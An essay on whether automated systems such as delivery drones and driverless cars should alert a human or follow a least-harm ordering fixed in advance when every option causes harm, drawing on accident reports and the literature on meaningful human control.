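# Moral dilemmas in real-time AI control: alerting a human or applying a least-harm rule fixed in advance

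## What has to be decided, and how much time there is

Automatic systems fly drones, steer cars and help run emergency services. Most of what they do, such as holding altitude, staying in a lane or picking the shorter route, raises no moral question. Occasionally, though, every action available to a system will hurt somebody or break a duty to somebody. Engineers can prepare for this either by having the system alert a person and wait for a decision, or by deciding in advance which harm counts as the least and having the system carry out that option.

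Suppose a drone is carrying blood to a hospital where a surgeon is waiting for it. Its main power fails over a town. It has wings and a small reserve battery, so it can still steer, but it cannot reach the hospital. It can come down on a busy road, where it may hit someone or cause a crash; on the roof of an occupied building, where it may injure the people inside; or in a river, where it will hit nobody but will sink with the blood.

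A moral dilemma is a situation in which every available action does serious harm or breaks a real duty. The drone's case is a dilemma because even the river, which looks like the harmless option, would mean harm to the patient. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) uses a broader definition, in which each of two options need only violate some common-sense agreement about what is good or bad. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) gives the examples of a medicine dispenser without enough for two patients and a rescue robot that has to decide which victims to help first. Dignum holds that such cases have no optimal solution, since different ethical theories recommend different actions. Some philosophers add that in certain "hard choices" neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good.

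The control structure is the arrangement of sensors, software, components and people that determines what the drone does next. A contingency is a situation, such as loss of power, that the designers foresaw and could prepare a response for. An alert is a request from the system that a person decide or take over. The default action is what the system does if nobody answers in time.

### A landing in Lake Zurich

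Something close to the drone example happened on 25 January 2019. A four-rotor drone built by the American company Matternet was carrying blood samples across Lake Zurich for Swiss Post, at a height of about 60 m. According to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Summarischer Bericht* (summary report), the drone lost its GPS signal at 10:10:05. Five seconds later its flight termination system, a unit that ends the flight in an emergency, released a parachute. Swiss Post later attributed the failure to a short circuit.

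At that moment the flight director, monitoring from a control room, saw an alert that the parachute had fired. He could do nothing about it. He had four commands (land, hold, resume, return) and could not trigger the parachute himself. The drone drifted down at about 4 m/s, a descent of about 15 seconds from 60 m, and sank. Nobody was hurt and the samples survived.

The contingency here was the loss of GPS for more than five seconds, one of six conditions that triggered the termination system. The others were battery failure, an abnormal attitude, an abnormal rate of descent, a drift of more than 100 m from the route, and leaving the permitted range of heights. None of the six refers to what is below the drone. The operator had dealt with that separately by routing the flights over ground with as few people as possible. So the people who planned the route had made most of the moral choice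 long before the short circuit.

### Rule, calculation or person

There are three moments at which someone can settle where the drone comes down.

Designers can settle it with a rule that the aircraft must land on water if main power fails and there is water within gliding distance. Such a rule is quick to execute and easy to inspect. But it leaves out the patient and any swimmers in the river unless the designers thought of them when they wrote it.

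Software can also settle it by a calculation made during the emergency. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple form of such a calculation for cars:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the probability of x if the vehicle takes that trajectory. For each trajectory, the software multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then selects the trajectory with the lowest total.

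Suppose the drone's designers set the severity of a death at 100, of a serious injury at 30 and of losing the blood at 5. The software estimates a 10% chance of killing someone on the road, a 5% chance of seriously injuring someone under the roof, and a certain loss of the blood in the river. Multiplying each probability by its severity gives 10 for the road, 1.5 for the roof and 5 for the river, so the drone heads for the roof. If the designers had classed blood as ordinary property and given its loss a severity of 1, the river would score 1 and the drone would head there instead. The drone's destination in the same emergency therefore depends on a severity score that the designers chose months earlier.

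Goodall thinks that estimating the probabilities is the most technically difficult part of the formula and assigning the severities is the most morally difficult. The distinction matters to the dispute because a run-time calculation can look like a decision made on the spot, even though the judgement about which harms are worse was made in advance, as it would be in a fixed rule. The calculation does use current facts, such as whether the road is empty, and a rule without them would do worse.

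Alternatively, a person can settle the dilemma during the emergency, using whatever reasons seem relevant then. Dignum notes that the person must have enough information when they intervene, which depends on the system's design as much as on the person.

Dignum also lists two options that fit this division less well. One is to regulate the surroundings so that the dilemma never arises, as with roads whose infrastructure controls the cars. The other is to let the system choose at random, on the view that it is better to make no deliberate choice between two wrongs. Random choice still depends on a rule fixed in advance, because somebody has to decide beforehand that the system will choose at random and which options it will choose from.

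### The decision window

Whether a person can make the choice depends first on how long there is to make it. The decision window runs from the detection of the dilemma to the last moment at which an action can still change the outcome:

decision window = time to harm − time the machine needs to carry out the action

Within it, a person has to do four things:

- notice the alert, perhaps while watching other drones;
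- understand it: where the drone is, what it can still reach, who is below, what it is carrying and for whom;
- choose between the road, the roof and the river;
- command the drone, and do so early enough for the signal to arrive.

In the first version of the example, the power fails when the drone is low and 4 seconds from the ground. If it needs 2.5 seconds to turn far enough to change where it lands, 1.5 seconds remain for all four steps. Goodall cites American highway guidance that gives drivers 200 to 400 m at 100 km/h, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive an unusual situation and respond. Goodall regards these distances as an upper bound because the guidance covers complicated manoeuvres such as approaching a toll gate. But 1.5 seconds is about a fifth of even the lower figure, and the drone's supervisor starts out further from the situation than a driver does. An alert in this version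 would come too late for the supervisor to act on it.

In the second version, the reserve battery can keep the drone in the air for 3 minutes. Suppose the river is 60 seconds away, the roof 30 and the road 20. The window is then 120 seconds for the river, 150 for the roof and 160 for the road. Two minutes is enough to read a map, and perhaps enough to ring the hospital and ask whether it has more blood. If it does, choosing the river does little harm and there is no longer a dilemma.

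However, the options expire one at a time. A person who takes 130 seconds to decide can still choose between the road and the roof, but the only landing place that endangers nobody on the ground is no longer available.

Both versions assume that the time to harm is known, but in practice it is an estimate. If the battery runs out 30 seconds sooner than the software calculates, the window for the river shrinks from 120 seconds to 90. Safe2Ditch, a NASA crash-management system for small drones, has a component that makes this estimate. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system uses the remaining flight time to pick a landing site, and starts the descent at once if no prepared site is within range. The software runs on the drone itself, partly so that it can respond without first contacting anyone.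 According to the paper, lack of time can make human intervention impossible when a drone is out of its operator's sight.

Late detection can also leave no time to intervene. A second Matternet drone crashed in Zurich on 9 May 2019, in a wood about 50 m from a kindergarten group. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390* shows that the drone's sensors recorded growing vibration from 10:38:22. At 10:38:46 the software stopped the motors and released the parachute, but its rope snapped and the drone fell from about 100 m. The log records the impact 2 seconds later, although a free fall from that height takes about 4.5 seconds. Both intervals were too short for anyone to act. The flight director could not use the 24 seconds before the parachute release, because the data on his screen did not show the vibration. The Board concluded that the flight director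 had no chance to intervene in either accident and recommended revising the conditions for the automatic trigger.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in controlling a system in relation to a loop, the repeating cycle in which the system senses, selects an action and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can step in, but the system carries on if they don't. A person off the loop has no part once the system is running.

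Usage varies. Dignum counts an autopilot with a human supervisor as "human-in-the-loop" control, though under the stricter vocabulary the supervisor is on the loop. The difference is substantial in an emergency. If the drone needs approval and none comes, it has no instruction and will come down wherever it happens to be, unless the designers supplied a default action. If it needs only the absence of a veto, it can act when no one responds.

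Civil drone regulation seems to be moving towards supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule for American drones flying out of sight, under which "flight coordinators" would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of piloting. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported complaints from industry groups and operators that the proposal effectively rules out a traditional pilot in the loop. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

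One person can be on the loop for some functions and off it for others. The Swiss flight director was on the loop for the drone's route, since he could tell it to hold or return, but he was off the loop for the parachute. We therefore learn little from the claim that a system "has a human on the loop" until we know which commands that human can give and in which situations they work.

### Three things to put in order

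A fixed ordering is a ranking of harms, duties or responses that someone sets before the system goes into use. People who argue about "ranking harms in advance" may have different rankings in mind.

Designers can rank duties. For the drone, "do not endanger people" might rank above "deliver the blood", and the software would look for the action whose worst violation is least serious. ETHAN, a program by Dennis and colleagues, works in a similar way.

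*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a "consequence engine" that ranks outcomes for a robot near a hole into which a person might walk. The engine simulates each action open to the robot and scores what happens to everyone involved, with 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Because a second ranking puts humans before robots, the software first keeps only the actions with the lowest score for humans, then chooses among those by what happens to the robot. The robot may therefore bump into a person, which it would normally avoid, to keep that person out of the hole.

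In an earlier experiment, small robots represented the people. With one "human" in danger, the rescuing robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The scores did not favor either human, so which one it saved depended partly on noise and on who moved first.

Designers can also rank components by deciding in advance which one gets control when several would act differently. NASA has worked on such designs, and the Swiss drones had a simple one. Once the termination system fired, it stopped the motors, and neither the navigation software nor the flight director could intervene. A ranking of components has moral consequences even if it doesn't refer to harm. Giving the parachute priority is prudent over a lake, but over the busy road in the example it would bring the drone down among the cars even if the navigation software could have reached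 the river.

### Where the question came from

The engineering side of the debate began largely with weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype that checks a military robot's proposed use of force before the robot acts. It is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. The software first tests the action against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war. If the action breaks none of them, the software looks for a rule of engagement that requires force, and blocks the action if it finds none. When force is permitted and required, it searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage. It also tells the operator when a constraint has stopped the robot. Arkin later told Robohub that his group had developed an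 "intervening" version for health care.

The governor could rely on a veto because the robot can always hold its fire, and a veto is enough when doing nothing is acceptable. But a veto doesn't help a machine like the falling drone, which will hit something whatever it does.

Goodall applied that second kind of case to road traffic. He argued that even an automated car with perfect sensors will sometimes crash. For example, a car boxed in at a red light cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up from behind. He also argued that some crashes involve a moral choice, such as when a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course but causes a worse one if it does not. A human driver would decide on the spot, but the car follows logic that a programmer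 wrote "ahead of time". Goodall considered this a major disadvantage of automated vehicles, and he saw no obvious way to encode human morality in software.

He still expected the computer to keep control in most dangerous situations, since asking a driver to take over a few seconds before a collision may be unrealistic. As a starting point, he proposed rules that most people would accept, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. Where the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, the car should brake and evade. This default is fairly good for a car, because a slower crash is usually milder. A drone without power cannot brake, so its designers have to find another default.

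## The case for asking a human

When the drone has 3 minutes of reserve battery, its supervisor has time to choose a landing place, though the software could choose sooner. People who want the software to alert the supervisor anyway argue that somebody must be answerable for the landing, that the choice takes judgement no rule can capture, and that some choices have no right answer until a person commits to one.

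### Someone answerable

The argument about responsibility grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Suppose a weapon selects its own target and kills civilians. Its operators did not choose the target, and its programmers knew nothing about the place it attacked. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap because a serious wrong has happened but it would be unfair to blame any particular person. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and diplomats at the United Nations soon adopted it. Liu and Xu point out in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the phrase still has no agreed definition.

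In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of human control on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for what they do. On this theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows they should help a stranger in trouble on the street but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for human control of it.

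The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background fails this condition. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The rule that the drone must land on water has a similar weakness, because the drone would respond to the water and not to whether anyone was swimming in it.

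The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate what the machine can do.

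The same thing could happen with the drone. The software company knows that its severity scores are rough guesses and expects each operator to revise them. The operator accepts responsibility for the flights but believes that doctors set the scores. If the drone then lands on the roof and injures a tenant, nobody will have both understood the ranking and expected to answer for it. An alert seems to solve this problem, because the supervisor would have seen on the map that the building was occupied and knowingly chosen to land there. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, therefore insist that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it begins.

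Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not go that far. Their tracking condition does not specify whose reasons the system must respond to, and they allow for those of designers, programmers and legislators. They point out that airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and that pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. They also discuss Roorda's argument that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control of a weapon even if no operator is involved in the attack itself. They agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) develops the same account for cars, and bases control more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers'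 reasons than on any direct causal link between them.

Instructions given earlier can satisfy tracking if they cover the reasons that turn out to matter and the machine can detect the relevant facts. "Use the river unless someone is in it or the hospital has no other blood" tracks those reasons better than "land on water", provided the drone has a camera and a data link to the hospital. It stops tracking them when it omits something relevant. If the building's caretaker rings to say that a fire drill has just emptied the top floors, a supervisor can use that information even though the rule has no condition for it. The responsibility argument therefore supports an alert where designers could not foresee what would matter. Elsewhere it requires only that somebody understood the rule and accepted responsibility for it.

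Meaningful human control also requires that the person alerted have the information and options to influence what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that being in the loop amounts to control, since a person may lack either. It would have been absurd, for example, to hold the Swiss flight director responsible for a parachute descent he could not affect. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) similarly criticizes the military practice of merely requiring an operator "in the kill chain". Operators often have little time and incomplete information, and they tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

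### What counts as proportionate

Rules for emergencies often contain words that somebody has to interpret. For example, the laws of war require the expected harm to civilians to be proportional to the military objective, but people can accept that principle and still not know what to do. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a situation that an American colonel described from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, which may have families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between the soldiers, any families inside and whoever the fighters attack next.

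In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) cites Aristotle's view that nobody could list in advance every consideration that might bear on a goal in every situation. People therefore need practical judgement as well as rules. She adds that even the principle of keeping one's promises leaves much open, such as whether it still applies when keeping a promise would lead to someone's death.

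Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, conclude that under meaningful human control as they define it, humans are enabled to make all moral decisions and machines make none. They define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as protection from death and injury.

This would rule out most automation if Van Diggelen and colleagues did not also distinguish making a decision from carrying it out. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because people made the decision before they launched it. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, or for an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues place these cases on a spectrum, with no sharp boundary, according to how much freedom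 the machine has in interpreting its instructions.

On this test, a drone told to "land in the river if main power fails" is close to the torpedo, while one told to "accept a risk to bystanders proportionate to the urgency of the delivery" is well past the mine. Goodall's formula falls somewhere between them, because the software's own probability estimates can change where the drone lands. Van Diggelen and colleagues exclude any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, that would exclude the formula too, though they leave borderline cases to expert judgement.

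They also set the condition that people who are given the moral decisions must have enough time and information to make them. Their example is a car on a highway that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver was never really in control, but will take the blame for a fault in the design. This is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An alert that reaches the drone's supervisor 1.5 seconds before the last useful moment would put the supervisor in the same position.

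For this reason, van Diggelen and colleagues do not recommend relying on alerts alone. They say that deciding before a problem arises (prior control) leaves more time for moral deliberation, while deciding as it happens (real-time control) makes use of fuller information. They think the best design will typically make moral decisions as early as possible and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments. They also give three reasons why armed forces want autonomous systems, each of which is also a reason an alert might go unanswered: radio links fail, some events move too fast for a remote operator, and there may be too many machines for the people available.

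The strength of the argument from judgement depends on why machines should not interpret terms like "proportional". If the reason is that they do it badly, the argument weakens as they improve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made this kind of claim in 2018, when they wrote that existing robots could not tell ordinary civilians from civilians apparently involved in armed resistance. Software has improved a lot since then. Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition reserves moral decisions for humans however capable the machine is, so it needs a further reason why a person should decide even where a machine would judge equally well. Chang offers one.

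### Options on a par

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that a choice like the one she faced, between a career in law and one in philosophy, is hard because of how the options compare. Neither career is better than the other. They are not equally good either, since a slightly higher salary in law would break a tie but would not settle this choice. They can still be compared, because people choose between careers for good reasons all the time.

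Ignorance does not explain the difficulty either. In New Philosopher's *Making hard choices*, an interview posted in October 2026, Chang imagines a god who can see both possible lives in every detail and still finds that neither is better. She concludes that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover all the ways options can compare, and adds a fourth relation, "on a par". Two options are on a par when they are very different in kind, each is better in some respects, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

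If that is right, it matters how people choose between such options. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, distinguishes intrinsic grounds for a choice, which come from how the options compare, from extrinsic ones such as saving time. She thinks it is intrinsically permissible to toss a coin when someone is uncertain which option is better or cannot compare them at all, but never when the options are on a par. In one of her cases, the choice is between foster homes for a child, where two homes might be good in very different ways and a coin toss would still be the wrong way to pick one.

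People can instead commit or drift, as Chang explained in a talk at Oxford in February 2025. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of someone choosing a partner from among Tom, Dick and Harry. If she commits to Harry, she puts herself behind something about him, which gives it a value it did not have before and makes Harry the best person for her to spend her life with. If she drifts, she chooses Harry intentionally but does not stand behind the choice, so Tom and Dick remain on a par with him.

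Chang then argues that a machine cannot commit on a person's behalf. The new value comes from the act of committing, so even a perfect prediction of what someone would commit to does not create it. Her 2025 draft gives the example of a hiring system that finds two candidates on a par: Arun, who is more productive, and Bing, who is a more creative team member. The system reports a hard choice, and the hiring committee discusses it and commits the firm to productivity. The system then increases the weight on productivity by just enough to put Arun ahead, and applies the new weight to later candidates. If the committee had only pretended to commit, the new weight would be wrong. The system would rank some candidates whom the committee still regarded as on a par, and would report hard choices where the committee saw easy ones.

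Chang therefore proposes that decision-making systems have a fourth possible output. Besides choosing one option, choosing the other or tossing a coin, a system could report a hard choice and hand it to a person. She held the same position in *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper. She said that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that redesigning AI systems to recognise hard choices would be expensive but necessary.

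Giving a human a veto would not satisfy her. In an interview published in English as *how to think rationally*, she considers a president deciding whether to order a drone strike that might kill a wanted terrorist and might also kill innocent people. An algorithm making this trade-off may rank striking above not striking when neither is better. A human on the loop can reject that answer, but nothing in it shows that the choice was hard. The technical work so far is modest. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project with "toy" models and a separate, early-stage project on the hard choices of senior military commanders.

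Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, connects hard choices with the argument from responsibility. Tracking requires a system to act on the balance of reasons, but sometimes the reasons do not favour either option. Tracing is also difficult if, for example, a system recommends giving an organ to one patient when there was a reasonable case for another. The doctor who follows the recommendation can show that it did not rest on bad reasons, which may be enough to protect her from blame. But she can't explain why this patient came first, and the value judgement behind the decision was not hers. Kozlovski mentions flagging such cases for a person as one possible remedy, but warns that a system which makes no recommendation in them could be of limited use if they are common. *The Specification Trap* (2025) agrees that some conflicts of value have no correct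 weighting, but holds that deferring to human judgement on every decision does not scale.

### Hard choices in a hurry

Most of Chang's examples, such as hiring and choosing a career, allow plenty of time, but she also applies her argument to urgent decisions. Her draft gives hiring, bail, and whether to swerve and hit one person instead of five as questions that nobody can properly settle by tossing a coin or redefining a term.

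Chang's objection to the coin toss concerns only what the comparison between the options permits, but she accepts that being in a hurry can be an extrinsic reason to toss a coin anyway. Her view is therefore compatible with a random choice when only 1.5 seconds are left, and presumably with a default action too.

With two minutes left, an alert is feasible, but it has a drawback that is absent from the career examples. Suppose the roof and the river are on a par and the road is clearly worse than both. Chang holds that there is no wrong choice between options on a par, so the supervisor cannot improve on the software by choosing between them. The alert's benefit is that a person makes the decision. But if the supervisor is still thinking after 155 seconds, both acceptable landings, the river and the roof, are out of reach and only the road is left.

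A choice made under an alarm is also probably not a commitment. A supervisor who picks the roof after 40 seconds, because they have to pick something, seems to have drifted. Chang regards drifting as a rational response to a hard choice, but it does not give the roof any new value, so nothing would seem to be lost if a default action had sent the drone there.

Another difficulty is that the supervisor is committing on behalf of other people. A person who commits to Harry makes Harry best for themselves, but the supervisor can't in the same way make the roof best for the tenants living under it. The hiring committee comes closer, since it commits a whole firm, but the firm gave it that job, and the tenants haven't given the supervisor any such authority.

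Chang told New Philosopher that choosing so as to minimise future damage is "profoundly mistaken" in a hard choice. She was talking about people who take the safest career because they fear choosing wrongly, and her reason was that in a hard choice there is nothing to get wrong. A rule that sends the drone where it will injure the fewest people is not motivated by that fear. It conflicts with her view only if the harms are on a par, which her career examples do not show.

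Chang's own design also allows people to decide earlier. The committee's commitment to productivity covers future candidates. In the same way, the hospital and the drone's operator could consider the road, the roof and the river before the first flight, commit to an order of priority, and have the drone follow it when there is no time to ask. Chang would insist that they really commit, and it is debatable whether anyone can do that about an emergency they have only imagined, although the committee also commits without having met its future candidates. She also concedes that human input may be too slow for some uses, and suggests that a system might skip hard choices that make little difference to the result. The alert is then needed mainly for dilemmas on which nobody has yet committed, and only when there is enough time for someone to do so.

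## The case for settling the choice beforehand

The drone's supervisor has two minutes before the river is out of reach, but the hospital and the operator have months before the first flight. They can use that time to find out how long a patient can usually wait for blood, who lives under the route and whether anyone swims in the river. They can also take advice, disagree and change their minds. People who favour a fixed ordering think the hospital and the operator should make the moral choice during those months, and the drone should then carry it out.

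### Months instead of seconds

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) accepts that training can speed up some ethical reactions, such as a soldier's readiness to give first aid, but holds that nothing can speed up reflective reasoning. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports a related argument about driverless cars from the bioethicist John Harris, who thinks a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation. His position only partly supports a rule fixed in advance, because he also objects to machines that select whom to hit.

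In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that the decisions that most need deliberation are about how to trade one kind of mistake against another. Suppose soldiers hear that a threat in their area involves a white van, and then they see one. They may let an attacker through if they hold back, or kill a family if they fire. No procedure removes both risks, so somebody has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other. Santoro thinks this has to be decided beforehand, because individual operators under time pressure will not decide it consistently.

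The drone's designers face the same problem if its camera picks up a shape in the river that could be a swimmer or a log. They have to decide how likely a swimmer must be before the drone heads for the roof instead of the river. If the drone alerts a human instead, they still have to decide how uncertain the identification must be before it sends the alert.

### The same answer for the same case

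If two supervisors deal with identical failures, one may choose the roof and the other the river. Whether a tenant gets hurt then depends on who is on shift. A rule would treat both cases alike. Consistency has little value if the rule is bad, but people can read a rule and object to it before anyone is hurt.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a rule of this kind. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, allows a car to swerve away from a collision only if:

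- swerving is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users;
- the car will not hit another vehicle or road user in its new path;
- no vehicle in the lane it enters has to brake unmanageably hard.

Read literally, the second condition forbids a car from scraping another vehicle even when that would save a pedestrian's life. The drafters may have had a good reason, such as doubt that a car can predict how bad a scrape will be. Critics can still challenge the condition now because it is written down, which would be impossible if the choice existed only in a driver's head.

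Decisions made one at a time can also add up to a result nobody would have approved. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a software agent that manages the diary of a research-group leader. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as short notice, but over a week most of the declined requests come from students who want supervision, which the leader regards as one of her main duties. She would not have noticed this pattern if she had approved each refusal individually. Similarly, successive supervisors might each have good reason to choose the roof without realising that the same housing estate bears the risk every time. People who write a rule for the whole route have more reason to ask who will bear the risk over a year.

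### A decision signed in advance

A fixed ordering can leave the decision with people. Devitt proposes that a military commander sign an "advance control directive", which governs an autonomous system during a specified period when people cannot intervene. The least controversial examples include instructions for robots that search a collapsed mine and for software that counters cyberattacks.

The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They run the system through many scenarios in simulation, slowing down the fast ones until a person can think through each decision. Then they write down:

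- what the system can do, and where it is vulnerable;
- the conditions it will operate in;
- the types of mission it may carry out, and within what limits;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who answers for which behaviour, separating what the manufacturer designed from what the commander authorised;
- what the system must record for a later review.

More senior commanders must understand the directive well enough to accept ultimate responsibility for using the system. Once deployed, the system compares what it detects with the scenarios in the directive and takes one of the authorised actions. It can use new facts, such as a loss of fuel that shortens its range, but it cannot exceed the commander's authorisation. When contact resumes, it transmits its record. The authority lasts for the period set in the directive, and Devitt does not add a separate expiry clause. A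 hospital would probably want one, because a new block of flats or a second blood bank could make last year's ordering wrong.

No armed force appears to use such directives. Devitt uses Australia as a case study but notes that it has not committed to the idea. The idea comes from medicine, where since the 1970s patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they later become unable to decide. Devitt admits there is a lot of evidence that these directives do not lead to the outcomes patients care about, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. They have helped some groups, such as people with dementia.

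Devitt answers that machines are easier to plan for than patients, since people can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind. The first reason is convincing, because an operator can keep a drone to one route and one kind of cargo, whereas nobody can restrict the course of a disease. The second seems to count against the proposal as much as for it. A doctor who sees that a directive doesn't fit the patient's condition can say so, but a drone will keep following its rule even when the rule doesn't fit the situation.

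A patient also decides about their own body, while the commander decides for other people. A supervisor who answers an alert decides for other people too, but those who make the decision months ahead can at least consult the tenants.

Someone who signs a directive might later argue that they could not have foreseen the particular accident. Baum and colleagues reply that a person has had an opportunity to prevent a harm if they could respond when it happened or could have taken precautions earlier against harms of that type. They think the earlier opportunity is enough to make someone answerable, meaning that others can demand an explanation. Being answerable does not make the person blameworthy, since the explanation may show that they did everything their role required. On this view, the people who ranked the roof above the river owe the injured tenant an explanation, even though they were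 asleep when the drone came down.

Baum and colleagues also concede that documents can create an illusion of control. A commander who signs after a ten-minute briefing has no more control than a supervisor who clicks "approve". Devitt's conditions exclude this in principle, because signing a directive on partial or misleading information does not make the commander morally responsible. In practice, an organisation might stop meeting those conditions once signing directives became routine.

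### Control without a live operator

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, makes the stronger claim that people can keep meaningful control of a system that nobody can guide or stop once it is running. He compares such a system to a thermostat. If he sets his office to 72°F, the thermostat switches the heating on and off without further input from him, but the temperature is still his doing. If a visiting colleague would become ill in a cold room, the thermostat cannot respond to that reason for more heat. Wood concludes that he would have failed in his duty to his colleague but would not have lost control of the thermostat. He therefore rejects the view of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that the system itself must track the relevant moral reasons.

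Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control depends on the policy loop. People control a system by limiting where, when and against what they use it, and those limits can make up for its defects. If a weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, its users can keep it away from building sites. Similarly, an operator whose drone cannot detect swimmers could fly it only at hours when nobody swims.

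He also argues that a person in the loop may have less control than a person outside it. He calls a system "will-extending" if people use it to achieve what they have decided they want, and "will-offloading" if they defer to its recommendations. A supervisor who gets the message "Recommended landing site: roof. Accept?" and accepts because the software is usually right has offloaded the decision, unlike the people who debated the ordering beforehand.

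Wood assumes that users act in good faith and understand their equipment, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. He says that his conclusion is not a positive argument for autonomous weapons. It is fairly weak, because his idea of control is undemanding. By his account, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is grossly negligent but still has meaningful control of the gun. He gives good reasons to think that the lack of a live operator doesn't make a system impermissible. Whether a particular ordering is acceptable depends on its content and how carefully people prepared it.

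### A supervisor who cannot act

Regulation 157 applies to cars whose occupant must be ready to take over. Hölzer writes that a request to take over moments before a collision "serves no meaningful purpose", so the car has to make the decision anyway. If that is right, the occupant does not make the car safer in such an emergency, but may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for what the car did.

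Elish (2019) introduced the phrase "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a repost of an Observer column, applies it to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car. Devitt adds the "cooked apple", a soldier whose reduced role in a decision system has left them unable to understand events or act on them, though they are neither wicked nor mad. Devitt holds that such a soldier is not responsible for the result.

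Waiting for a person can itself cause harm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power cut in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025. The cars already had a rule to treat such junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes they also asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

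Drone operators could run into the same difficulty, although crossing a junction is not a moral dilemma. A GPS failure over a city would affect every drone in the air, and all of them would alert the same few supervisors within seconds. A team staffed for one emergency a week could not handle all those alerts, but a rule on board each drone would still work.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The main objection to a fixed ordering is that it will fail in situations its designers did not imagine. Nyholm quotes the design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi, who argues that principles that seem to solve invented crash scenarios may not work in similar real situations. Baum and colleagues assume that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If so, no list of rules can be complete. For example, a boat on the river is normally a reason for the drone to land elsewhere, but a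 rescue boat whose crew could recover the blood may be a reason to land nearby.

Santoro replies that if a situation is too strange for a system built on extensive experience, a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. He concludes that predetermined rules matter most in novel and ambiguous situations, because individual intuition is most likely to fail there.

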